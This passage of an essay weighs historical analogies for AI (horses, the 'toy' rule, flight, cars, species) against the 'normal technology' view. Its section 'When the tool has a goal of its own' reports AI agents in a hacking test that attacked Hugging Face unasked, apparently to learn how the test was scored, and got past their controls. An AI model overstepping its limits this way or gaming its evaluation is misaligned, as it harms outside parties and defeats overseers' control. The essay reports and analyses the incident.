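Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, applied this history to people in a December 2025 essay called *Horses*. He argued that engines improved steadily for two centuries, and for most of that time had little effect on horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. He fears that AI will overtake human workers just as abruptly, and sooner. His evidence includes his own job, which had involved answering many questions from new colleagues. Within about six months of Claude being able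 to answer some of them, he was getting 80% fewer.

His figure for horses is wrong. On Kilby's numbers, the horse population fell 60% from 1930 to 1950, and adding the remaining town horses would change that only slightly. It took from 1915 to 1960 to fall by nearly 90%. The corrected numbers still show a long rise followed by a decline that sped up, and Csorba found that the decline was fastest after 1950. Engines took over one kind of work after another, as somebody built a suitable machine and made it cheap enough, and the numbers show no single moment when engines became as good as horses.

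The earlier engines also affected horses, by giving them more work. A technology that at first raises demand for a worker may later replace that worker. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) includes a rival comparison of workers to coal, whose use grew when engines began to burn it more efficiently. If human work is like coal, making it more productive would increase demand for it. DeLong answers that people can be like both horses and coal, because AI will affect different workers differently.

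The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in the early 1980s, but his fears have not come true so far. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that American unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 peak, and that median real wages have not fallen as he expected. That record is a reason for caution about Jones's forecast, but a weaker reason to be confident that the forecast is wrong, because in 1900 there was an even longer record of engines creating work for horses.

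Economists often answer such fears with comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything can gain by specialising in whatever they are least bad at. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) considers the objection that horses must have had a comparative advantage too. They did, and Csorba's survey shows that in 1956 mules still made sense on some cotton and tobacco farms too small to justify a tractor. But about two-thirds of the farms that used horses or mules did so for fewer than ten days that year. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is useful work left to do, but not that the work will pay enough to cover a person's living costs or a horse's upkeep.

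The largest difference between horses and workers is that horses belonged to the people who decided whether to replace them. RethinkX stresses that horses had no say and no stake in what happened, whereas people can own machines and choose how to share what the machines produce. An owner who found a tractor cheaper stopped breeding horses, so lost work led directly to fewer horses. Losing a job does not threaten a person's existence so directly. This is a strong reason to reject the comparison as a forecast of what will happen to people, but a much weaker reason to reject it as a forecast of wages. Workers can also retrain, which horses mostly could not, though RethinkX adds that this helps only if AI cannot do the new jobs as well.

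Jones's claim, without the horse analogy, is that a steadily improving machine can displace workers quickly once it does their work for less than they need to be paid. His own experience supports this for one task. A comment on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* offers a simple model of wages in general, in which technology that helps workers competes with technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 1 or 2% a year and the second by more than 10%, human labour eventually becomes obsolete, but if the first improves fast enough, people can stay employed indefinitely. We can't infer either rate for AI from the history of horses.

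## Whether looking like a toy predicts anything

The car is a single case, so using its history as evidence about AI requires showing that inventions people took for toys succeed more often than other inventions. Technology investors have a rule to that effect, which grew out of an older and more careful theory.

### From "not good enough" to "toy"

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, set out his theory of disruptive technology in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). His main example was the disk drive. In 1981 minicomputer makers could buy an 8-inch drive that held 60 megabytes and cost about $50 per megabyte. The new 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes, was slower and cost about $200 per megabyte. Minicomputer makers didn't want it, so their suppliers paid it little attention. But the new drive was smaller and had a lower total price, which suited desktop computers.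 Its capacity then grew faster than the minicomputer makers' needs, until it was good enough for them too. Of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives, only one became a major maker of 5.25-inch drives.

In a January 2010 blog post, reprinted in Mediaite's *When Toys Disrupt*, the investor Chris Dixon turned this theory into a slogan: the next big thing "always starts out being dismissed as a 'toy.'" Techdirt's *The Next Big Innovation Will Start Out Looking Like A Toy* (2010) pointed out that this goes further than Christensen's theory, which only requires established companies to think the new product isn't good enough. The theory would apply to the 5.25-inch drive, for example, even if nobody had thought it was a toy.

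Dixon's example was the telephone, which could at first carry a voice only a mile or two. Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, declined to buy it because its main customers, businesses and railways, seemed to have no use for it. In Dixon's account, Western Union didn't foresee how quickly telephones and their lines would improve.

He never claimed that every toy succeeds. He advised people to treat a product as a process and ask whether outside forces, such as cheaper chips or faster internet connections, will keep improving it. Wikipedia would have looked like a toy in 2001 to anyone who judged only its articles. But volunteers improved the articles faster than vandals damaged them, while what people needed from an encyclopaedia stayed about the same.

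Dixon's later versions of the claim are more cautious. *Why the Next Big Thing Will Look Like a Toy* (Dixon, 2017) replaced "always" with "often". *The next big tech trend will start out looking like a toy*, an extract from his book *Read Write Own* (2024), adds that a disruptive product must conflict with how established companies make money. A better phone battery, for example, fits Apple's business, so a start-up has little chance of beating Apple at making one.

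The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future. In 2007 Christensen said it predicted that the iPhone would not succeed, because the iPhone was a better version of an existing product. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of Christensen's examples, and only seven fitted all four of the theory's main elements. In the book extract, Dixon says Dell and Microsoft missed smartphones as Western Union missed the telephone, but in a 2020 essay smartphones are his example of a technology that established companies pioneered and whose value was obvious in advance.

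### What Western Union did about the telephone

The best-known evidence for the telephone story is a fabricated memo in which a Western Union committee calls the device "hardly more than a toy". According to Wondermark's *True Stuff*, the text first appeared in print in 1968, in an engineering journal, and the man who published it later explained that he had combined two versions circulating among engineers. Chauncey Depew, often named as the memo's recipient and as president of Western Union, was a railway lawyer who never held that job.

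The company probably did turn down an offer. The commonly quoted price of $100,000 comes from Alexander Graham Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, who told the story more than 35 years later. Hochfelder (2002), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, cites letters from Bell's backer and future father-in-law, Gardiner Hubbard, which suggest that talks lasted about a year, from October 1876 to December 1877.

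There is better evidence that William Orton, who really was Western Union's president, called the telephone a toy. Hochfelder cites an 1884 book for this, and Depew gave a fuller account in a 1924 memoir. Hubbard had offered Depew a one-sixth share of the invention for $10,000, and Depew asked Orton for advice. Orton replied that there was nothing in it "except as a toy", and that if it had any value, Western Union owned an earlier patent by the inventor Elisha Gray. In another account, Depew recalled Orton warning that Western Union would take the business away from Bell.

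Western Union then hired Thomas Edison to design a better telephone and used its existing poles and wires to open exchanges. Bell's company sued in 1878. In the settlement of November 1879, Western Union left the telephone business and handed over its exchanges in 55 cities, in return for 20% of Bell's rental income from telephones for 17 years (Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*). With exchanges in that many cities, Western Union was not treating the telephone as a toy. It lost the market largely because Bell had a strong patent, which had nothing to do with how the first telephones looked.

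Historians disagree about Orton's motives. Wondermark's account stresses that Orton hated Hubbard, who had lobbied for a government telegraph service to compete with Western Union. But Hochfelder found letters showing that they were on friendly terms and Orton once had Hubbard home to dinner. *WU v. Bell* (2010) summarises another historian's view that the two men had very different ideas of what the communications industry should be. Orton could have seen the telephone's potential under either explanation.

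The clearest dated verdict on the telephone comes from Bell's rival Elisha Gray, who wrote to his lawyer on 1 November 1876 that "as a toy it is beautiful" but that its commercial value would be limited (Today in Science History, *Elisha Gray Quotes*). That June, however, Bell had received a letter saying that the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, considered it the most wonderful thing he had seen in America (Today in Science History).

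Some enthusiasts correctly expected the telephone to be important but misjudged how people would use it. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary, which sent news, stock prices, concerts and lectures by telephone to more than 6,000 subscribers. Radio later made this use of the telephone obsolete, as American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) recounts.

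### The aeroplane's critics

Many of the famous dismissals of aircraft are real, but most claimed that flight was impossible, not that a working machine was a toy. For example, a *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903 predicted that a machine that could really fly might take one to ten million years to develop. The editorial appeared two days after Samuel Langley's aeroplane crashed into the Potomac and 69 days before the Wright brothers flew.

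The editorial itself argued from analogy. According to IFLScience, its writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight and a bird with no wings ten thousand, then multiplied these figures to allow for the poorer materials engineers had to use. The writer did not ask whether engineers improve machines the way natural selection improves birds. But the editorial was right about Langley's machine. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* agrees that the machine was a fiasco and adds that it barely flew even after another engineer redesigned it years later.

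The astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article in October 1903 explaining why people could not fly. *They Wouldn't Believe* gives the authority of scientists like him as one reason Americans doubted the first reports about the Wrights. Newcomb also made a narrower claim, that he considered it proven that no practicable machine could carry people long distances through the air. The Wrights' longest flight in 1903 covered 852 feet, so it did not refute this claim. By the time Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted it in 1911, Harry Atwood had flown from St. Louis to New York in stages.

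The best-known dismissal of aircraft as toys is attributed to Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies in 1918. He supposedly said that aeroplanes were interesting toys of no military value, but there is no good source for those words. Great Aviation Quotes has a milder version dated 1911, in which flying is "fine as a sport" but worthless in war. On the eve of the war, the French still widely regarded aviation as a sport, while their army watched it with cautious interest (Robène (2013), in *Les sports aériens*). But a French military text on the manoeuvres of autumn 1911, reproduced on asoublies1418.fr, describes aeroplanes as no less indispensable to armies than guns or rifles. By 1926 Foch expected aircraft to be one of the great factors in the next war, according to WW1HA's *Special Topics*.

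Two other popular quotations are more poorly sourced. Kelvin's supposed remark that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible is a misquotation, though he did write in 1896 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in flight other than ballooning. No head of the US Patent Office is known to have announced that everything that could be invented had been. Great Aviation Quotes' *They Didn’t Say That* cites a 1915 magazine anecdote about a Patent Office clerk who resigned in 1833 because he thought so, but nobody has found his resignation letter.

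Some people did dismiss the telephone and the aeroplane, while others expected a great deal of them. The false quotations mislead anyone trying to learn from this record by exaggerating how much people ridiculed important inventions.

### Toys that stayed toys

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing a rule from successes while overlooking failures. Some early verdicts on the telephone, the car and the aeroplane look foolish now because we know those inventions succeeded. Testing whether being called a toy predicts success also requires looking at inventions that were called toys and remained toys, which are harder to find because few people write books about them.

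In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow metal ball on a pivot above a boiler. Steam entered the ball and escaped through two bent nozzles on opposite sides, which made it spin. It did no useful work. The first widely used steam engine, Thomas Newcomen's of 1712, pumped water out of mines and worked differently. It condensed steam under a piston, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Jets of steam do turn modern turbines, some 1,800 years after Hero's ball, but if the toy rule gives a toy that long to succeed, it is hard to see what would count as a failure.

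Potters in ancient Mexico made small clay animals with wheels, many of them between about AD 600 and 900. They had worked out the wheel and axle, but nobody in the region is known to have used wheels for transport before the Spanish arrived. The usual explanation is that the region had no horses or oxen to pull carts and much of the land was steep. In Dixon's terms, no outside force was making the wheel more useful. The figurines may have been ritual objects rather than toys, since archaeologists have found some in graves.

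In 2014 an app called Yo let people send each other the word "Yo" and little else. Ingram made fun of it, then remembered how badly he had underestimated Twitter, cited Dixon's rule and wondered whether he was in any position to judge. The app faded within a couple of years. In February 2024 a podcast, *Why The Next Big Thing Looks Like a Toy* (2024), applied the same rule to Apple's Vision Pro headset two days after its release. The headset is a poor fit for the rule, because Dixon has scrappy outsiders in mind and this was a $3,499 product from one of the world's largest companies.

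The rule also became popular among people selling NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that often came with a cartoon picture. *Kids’ Stuff*, a 2022 essay by Richard Woodall in the magazine Real Life, calls the rule "rhetorical ju-jitsu" because it turns every criticism of a product into a sign that the critic has missed something. By September 2022, monthly trading in NFTs had fallen by more than 90% from its January peak.

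Many successes never looked like toys. Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, gives Standard Oil, US Steel and Boeing as examples. Woodall adds that Google and Facebook beat rivals offering similar services, so their success did not depend on competitors misunderstanding what they were. Some failures also looked very promising at first. Prominent investors expected the Segway scooter, introduced in 2001, to earn a fortune, but the company sold only about 140,000 in almost twenty years, many of them for tours and security patrols.

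### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 new inventions appear and 50 of them (5%) will become very important. Suppose also that people call 60% of the eventual successes toys, and 50% of the failures. These numbers are invented, because nobody has collected the real ones.

People then call 30 of the 50 successes and 475 of the 950 failures toys. Of the 505 inventions called toys, 30 (5.9%) succeed. Learning that people called an invention a toy raises its chance of success only from 5% to 5.9%, even though people called most of the successes in this example toys.

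The odds of success after hearing the label are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two percentages, which measures how much more often people apply the label to successes than to failures. Here the odds start at 1 to 19 and the ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. The table keeps the 5% starting point and changes the other numbers.

| Successes called toys | Failures called toys | Chance of success for an invention called a toy |
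| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 24% |
| 60% | 80% | 3.8% |

The second row is Dixon's original rule, that the next big thing always starts out being called a toy. Even if that were true, more than nine in ten of the inventions that people called toys would fail. An invention called a toy would have an even chance of success only if people used the label for every success and for only about one failure in nineteen. The last row shows that the label could even lower an invention's estimated chance of success, since many things that look like toys are toys.

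If being called a toy raises the estimated chance that an invention will succeed, not being called one must lower it. In the first row, 20 of the 495 inventions that nobody called toys succeed, or about 4%. Someone who is encouraged when critics laugh at a product should therefore be slightly discouraged when they take it seriously, though nobody who uses the rule to promote a product seems to be.

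Y Combinator gives a reason why being called a toy might help a product. People forgive the faults of something they use for fun, so they keep using it and tell the makers what to improve. Large companies also ignore it until it is too late to copy or buy it. If so, start-ups with toy-like products may do better than others. But the advantage depends on rivals not paying attention, and AI's developers have had plenty of attention.

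Dixon's condition about outside forces is more useful than the label "toy". Cheaper chips improved many products, and someone could have measured the fall in price without knowing whether people dismissed those products as toys. Wikipedia meets the condition, but the Mexican figurines don't.

### Whether AI ever looked like a toy

Some people dismissed early language models. In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published an article in *MIT Technology Review* about the mistakes of the newly released GPT-3. In one test, they described a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person was dead. In December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT, Ian Bogost advised readers of *The Atlantic* to treat it "like a toy, not a tool". Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was a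 mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important.

These were reasonable descriptions of the systems at the time. GPT-3 made absurd mistakes, and lawyers who trusted ChatGPT in 2023 cited court cases that did not exist. But the descriptions were poor guides to later models, and the toy label no longer fits. OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, and by September 2026 the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

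But counting this as a success for the rule would be survivorship bias, because it leaves out earlier chatbots that people were right to dismiss. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after users taught it to post racist messages, and in 2018 Facebook closed its assistant M, which had relied heavily on human staff.

AI isn't a good example of Dixon's pattern in any case. *Inside-Out vs. Outside-In* (Dixon, 2020) divides new computing technologies into those that established institutions pioneer and those that start on the fringes. The first kind needs a lot of money and formal training, and most people can see its value before it exists. Dixon put machine learning in this group because it came from university and corporate laboratories. The toy-like technologies belong to the second group, along with blogs and open-source software. In the extract from his 2024 book, he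 writes that few people doubt the importance of AI, and he gives blockchains as the present-day technology that people underrate. He has a financial interest in that example, since he runs a fund that invests in blockchain companies. Even so, he is the rule's best-known advocate, and he does not use it to argue for AI.

The history fits his classification fairly well. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, a year before GPT-3. ChatGPT is a less clear case, since it was a free product with obvious faults and it caught Google by surprise. But Google had been building language models for years and was surprised only by how popular a chatbot could be.

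### Wings and rockets

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, draws a different lesson from the history of flight. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, to the arrival of an engine light enough for powered flight. On this comparison, the AI of 2020 was like an aeroplane of 1910, dangerous and crude but about to transform war, trade and travel.

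Brooks compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. He argues that a hundred years of improvements to aeroplanes would never get anyone there, because the journey requires rockets, which work on other principles. He adds that we don't know how hard the problem is. If the Earth were much larger, chemical rockets might never have been powerful enough to leave it, and human-level AI might be similarly far beyond any method we can now imagine.

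Brooks and Dixon can therefore draw different conclusions about the future from the same flimsy aeroplane. Brooks accepts that a crude machine may become enormously important but still thinks there is a limit to where it can go. Unlike the car analogy, his includes a destination the machine can't reach, the Moon, which makes it a useful rival.

But the limit is the part of the comparison for which Brooks has the least evidence. An aeroplane can't reach the Moon because its wings need air and its engines need oxygen, and engineers can explain where both run out. Brooks doesn't identify anything in deep learning that would impose a similar limit. He says he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy that fitted them, so the analogy explains his view clearly but isn't evidence for it.

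A commenter on his essay raised another difficulty, which is that little lies between the Earth and the Moon, while many useful abilities lie between the AI of 2020 and a human mind. The commenter preferred a comparison with chemistry. People once thought that only a vital force could produce the substances of living things, but chemists then learned to make them one after another.

AI's progress since 2020 fits the reader's comparison better. Developers have added new training methods, especially rewards for correct reasoning, but the leading models are still deep neural networks. They are far better than most people at mathematics and programming but still do badly at some open-ended research, so it has turned out that machines can reach human level in some abilities before others. Brooks could reply that the remaining abilities are the ones that need a rocket. He may be right, but far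 fewer remain than in 2020, and he expected to wait a very long time.

### No date and no ceiling

The toy rule can still support the modest claim that today's version of a technology is probably not the last, so its present faults are weak evidence about what it will eventually do. This was worth saying to people who judged language models by the cranberry juice error. It is less useful in 2026, when hardly anyone believes AI has stopped improving.

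The rule doesn't predict how long a technology will take to become important. Western Union was running telephone exchanges across the country within three years of Gray's letter, the car needed about three decades to become common, and practical steam engines came well over a thousand years after Hero's ball. The telephone, the car and Hero's ball could all have looked like toys at the start. The speed of the outside forces might help a forecaster estimate the wait, but that means measuring how quickly computing gets cheaper, how much companies spend and how well new training methods work.

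Christensen's theory also doesn't predict how far a product will eventually improve. It compares how fast the product improves with how fast its customers' needs grow, and predicts what happens when the product becomes good enough for them. The small disk drive took over once it could hold what a minicomputer needed, but how much further its capacity could grow depended on physics and engineering, which the theory doesn't cover. The theory is equally consistent with an AI system that becomes good enough to do most office work and then stalls, and with one that goes on to become a superintelligence.

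## Choosing between comparing AI to a mind and to a machine

Two people can agree on everything AI does today and still expect very different futures, because one thinks of it as a new species and the other as a new kind of car. The one who pictures a species expects a rival and worries about what it will want, while the other expects a tool that spreads through society over decades, and asks who will own it and what people will have to build around it. The embryo comparison doesn't show which view is right. An embryo is alive, which makes it closer to the species, but nobody knows whether it will grow into a rival.

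The fifth check is to try a rival analogy that fits equally well, and the species and car analogies are rivals to each other. Comparing them on the properties their conclusions depend on is more useful than asking which one AI resembles more overall.

### Six properties of AI in late 2026

| Property | Species | Embryo | Car | AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursues goals | Yes, its members do | No | No | Yes, within tasks |
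| Improves its own design | No, natural selection changes it slowly | No, it follows an inherited programme | No | Partly, with people directing |
| Comes in exact copies | No | Rarely, as identical twins | Nearly, from a factory | Yes |
| Depends on human operators | No | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Needs infrastructure | Only a habitat | An egg or a womb | Roads, fuel and repairs | Chips, electricity and data centres |
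| Has makers who understand it | It has no makers | It has no makers | Yes | Partly |

Pursuing a goal here means only steering towards an outcome and trying another way if the first is blocked. AI agents, which are models allowed to use software on their own, clearly do this. A thermostat also steers towards an outcome, but it has only one way to reach its set temperature, while an agent working on a computer has thousands of ways to reach its goal.

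The evidence on AI self-improvement is mixed. AI's own work probably explains most of the recent speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, but when Epoch asked two models to invent a training method, they fell far short of the one humans invented.

A trained model is a set of files, so it is easy to copy, but running it well still takes people. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that developers rely on tens of thousands of people to rate models' answers. People also have to check an agent's work, because even one that succeeds nine times in ten, which makes for a good demonstration, still fails once in ten. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

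*AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, covers the last two rows. Training and running these models requires specialised hardware, and the leading ones are so expensive to train that developers update them infrequently. The mathematics is not mysterious, but the abstractions a model forms internally are often obscure, and some may match no human concept. Farrell and Shalizi compare the craft of making models work well to alchemy.

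AI therefore matches the car in three rows, the species in one, and neither in two. Different conclusions depend on different rows, so the row count can't determine which comparison to trust. The rows on operators and infrastructure matter most for predicting how soon AI will change hospitals, and there the car is the better guide. The rows on goals and operators matter for judging whether people could lose control, and there the two comparisons disagree.

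Dependence on operators is also the entry most likely to change, because it is partly up to the companies using the AI. If a company decides that supervision costs too much and lets its agents run alone for a week, its AI becomes less like a car even if the technology hasn't advanced.

### The case for a normal technology

The best-known case for comparing AI to a machine is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor scientific breakthroughs. They apply the word even to technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, adds the car to the list. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence,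 as people usually conceive of it, an incoherent idea.

They distinguish three steps in their argument about speed. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organisations use the products and rearrange their work around them. Different things limit the speed of each step, so rapid invention need not produce rapid change. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, as the car's did.

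Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives examples of slow adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried one on a given day. The share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though everyone involved knows the problems this causes.

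They also answer people who expect AI to remove such obstacles by improving itself. Many of the limits on AI's power, they argue, lie outside the AI, in laws, institutions and physical processes that a better design doesn't change. This is a good argument about economic change, since a hospital that needs a regulator's approval for a new device has to wait for it however advanced the device is.

This argument is weaker when applied to harm. Someone who wants to profit from AI has to wait for customers, contracts and permits, but a system that breaks into a computer network doesn't need the network's owner to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat safety separately, arguing mainly that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. In 2025 they wrote that this did not seem "particularly hard".

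They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, and results from 2026 have begun to test this. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. But the ten best AI forecasters only managed a statistical tie with a team of ten professionals, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The prediction has survived, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to about a quarter of a point.

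They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, so this doesn't refute the prediction either, but the prediction now looks less safe than it did in 2025.

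### Libraries, markets and chatbots

Farrell and colleagues, writing in *Science*, also think AI is a technology, but they reject the comparison with electricity and instead compare AI to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Print lets people use what others know. A market goes further and compresses information into a new form. A coffee buyer doesn't have to know about a failed harvest or a port strike, because the price already reflects both.

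A large model does something similar with text, pictures and code. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's drafts. The chatbot seems like a person because people find large social systems hard to think about and have always told stories about characters instead. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

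This comparison explains why models are familiar with human life, and it raises questions that the species comparison leaves out, such as whether writers get paid and whether everyone's prose will start to sound the same. It also recognizes that AI can cause harm. Before 2008, central banks watched a few simplified measures of the economy and missed the trouble building up in housing. Societies also needed libel law, peer review and deposit insurance before they could live comfortably with print, science and banks.

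The account is less convincing about what models cannot become. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger would not change this, though they allowed that some other artificial system might one day be an agent. Farrell and Shalizi repeated in May 2026 that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That may be true of a model that only continues a text. But developers have since trained models with rewards for completing tasks, connected them to software and let them work for hours. The resulting systems meet the table's definition of pursuing a goal, regardless of where their knowledge came from.

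Bureaucracies can pursue ends that none of their staff would choose, and they are very hard to shut down. So even if AI is like a bureaucracy, people could still lose control of it.

### When the tool has a goal of its own

In the summer of 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, a swarm of AI agents coordinated a successful attack on Hugging Face, an outside company where developers share AI models. Platformer reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating the attack and produced a 91-page report. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

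Nobody had asked the agents for this attack. Cars kill many people, but they don't leave their assigned task to find out how a test is graded. The incident also goes against the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not while they are developing it. These agents did their damage during development, and they got past the controls around them.

A defender of the normal technology view could call this an industrial accident. Steam boilers used to explode, and inspection and insurance eventually made them fairly safe. OpenAI can likewise improve the barriers around its tests, and the defender could add that the agents were in a hacking exercise. This defence is reasonable, but the methods that made boilers and other machines safe assumed that the machine would not respond to them, for instance by looking for a gap in an inspection. Engineers who work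 on AI agents can't assume that.

The incident gives only limited support to the species comparison. An animal's drives to eat, survive and reproduce last its whole life and shape everything it does, but the aim METR found came from the test the agents were taking. A system that goes too far in pursuit of a score is very different from a rival with lasting interests, and one attack doesn't show that AI will become such a rival.

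Some critics argue that the normal technology view infers too much from the slowness of AI's effects. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that these effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A change can indeed take thirty years and still be of a new kind. This matters for the control argument, which has no premise about speed. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, holds that people can't treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects. His claim is conditional, so his expectation needs a separate argument.

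### "But AI is different"

*But AI is Different* (2026), a guest post on a Substack newsletter, raises the suspicion that people who say agents break the pattern of past technologies would say this about any pattern. It gives three examples. The first argument is that people have kept others in bondage for thousands of years, so perhaps they can control AI, to which believers that AI is different reply that slaves had human goals and limited power. The second is that neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly maximise anything, so perhaps AI won't, and believers reply that a sufficiently intelligent system will find ways to do so. The third is that no firm sacks its programmers to buy more chips, so self-improvement must be some way off, and believers reply that a more advanced system will get round limits that look binding to us.

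According to the post, believers who reply this way put superintelligence outside every reference class, assume that enough intelligence removes any bottleneck, and describe the system so vaguely that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way they need. No evidence could then count against their view. The post gives this as the reason well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk of disaster at 1% or at 50%.

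It also notes that scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output. If explaining the past is that difficult, predicting an unprecedented machine by argument alone should be harder.

A comment under the post, from an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, answers that this works in both directions. If the future is so hard to predict, it is also hard to know that AI belongs with coerced populations or with past panics about technology. The commenter concludes that people should be very uncertain, and that great uncertainty with high stakes is a reason for caution. (It admits to having an interest in the matter.)

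A better reply, from another comment, is that nobody could have described how electricity, television, the internet or telephones would automate all human intellectual work. How AI could do so is much clearer, so the fact that earlier technologies didn't is less persuasive evidence that AI won't. The same commenter thinks the record of those technologies is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor rely on it most.

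Knowing how something works can outweigh a base rate. At the start of 1945, no single bomb had ever destroyed a city, but physicists at Los Alamos expected one to do so because they had measured how many neutrons a splitting atom releases and had already run a controlled chain reaction in Chicago. This evidence mattered far more than the record of earlier bombs. Knowing the mechanism helps less in predicting when something will happen. Physicists also understood nuclear fusion in the 1950s, but the long record of missed deadlines since then has been a better guide to when it would supply electricity.

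The physicists could rely on their mechanism because they had observed its parts. The believers' replies can be sorted by the same test. Developers have watched AI agents share discoveries, write most of the code for an experiment and attack a company without instructions, so an argument can fairly use those abilities against a precedent. Nobody has watched an AI get round a shortage of chips or laboratory time by being clever, so anyone who relies on that is doing what the post complains of.

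Sceptics can also protect their view from evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough announced tomorrow should change how sympathetic anyone is to their position. This follows from their claim that capabilities and effects advance at different speeds, but it means that almost no news about capabilities can count against them. To their credit, they have made predictions that could prove wrong, and they admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis may be wrong, which they think more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

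General scepticism about AI can also lead to poor forecasts. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sympathetic to such scepticism and starts from the principle that crazy things rarely happen. But he describes a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at only 2.3%. AI reached it in July 2025. Events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so this miss alone proves little, but it is the kind of miss to expect from people who give base rates too much weight. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will go, not the direction.

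*Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the word "magic". Sceptics used to say that AI would be dangerous only if someone could magically find billions of dollars of computing power and magically scale the models up a thousand times. Companies then raised the billions by ordinary means. This is a reason to ask what a step would require instead of just calling it magic, though other things people have called magic may stay impossible.

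### Whether to argue by analogy at all

Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, argued in 2024 that people should largely stop using analogies for AI. He collected examples of people comparing AI to an invited alien species, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons, a summoned demon and the Terminator. He accepted that such comparisons can help to explain an idea, but objected that they make listeners feel they have a specific and credible model of how AI will behave when the comparisons aren't based on one.

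In his best example, he asked why Ajeya Cotra's analogy should use a baby chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-raised creature could turn on its owner. But to show that AI probably will, Cotra needed a reason to think AI resembles the chimpanzee more than the dog, and her story doesn't include one.

The swap works because it takes only seconds to show listeners a choice they had not noticed. It doesn't show that the golden retriever is the better comparison. Dogs are gentle because people bred them to be over thousands of years, while AI developers have been selecting for good behaviour for less than a decade and know much less about what they are getting. Raising this difference moves the discussion from animals to selection, which is what Barnett wanted.

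He himself expected AI systems to take on roles shaped for people, to share human concepts because they learn from human data, and to improve step by step under growing oversight. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends.

One reply was that extrapolating from current trends is also reasoning by comparison. The word "straightforward" suggests that AI's path will continue in a straight line, which nobody had shown. Others can at least criticize an explicit analogy such as "AI is like a chimpanzee", but people who cite current trends may be making a comparison without stating it or even noticing it.

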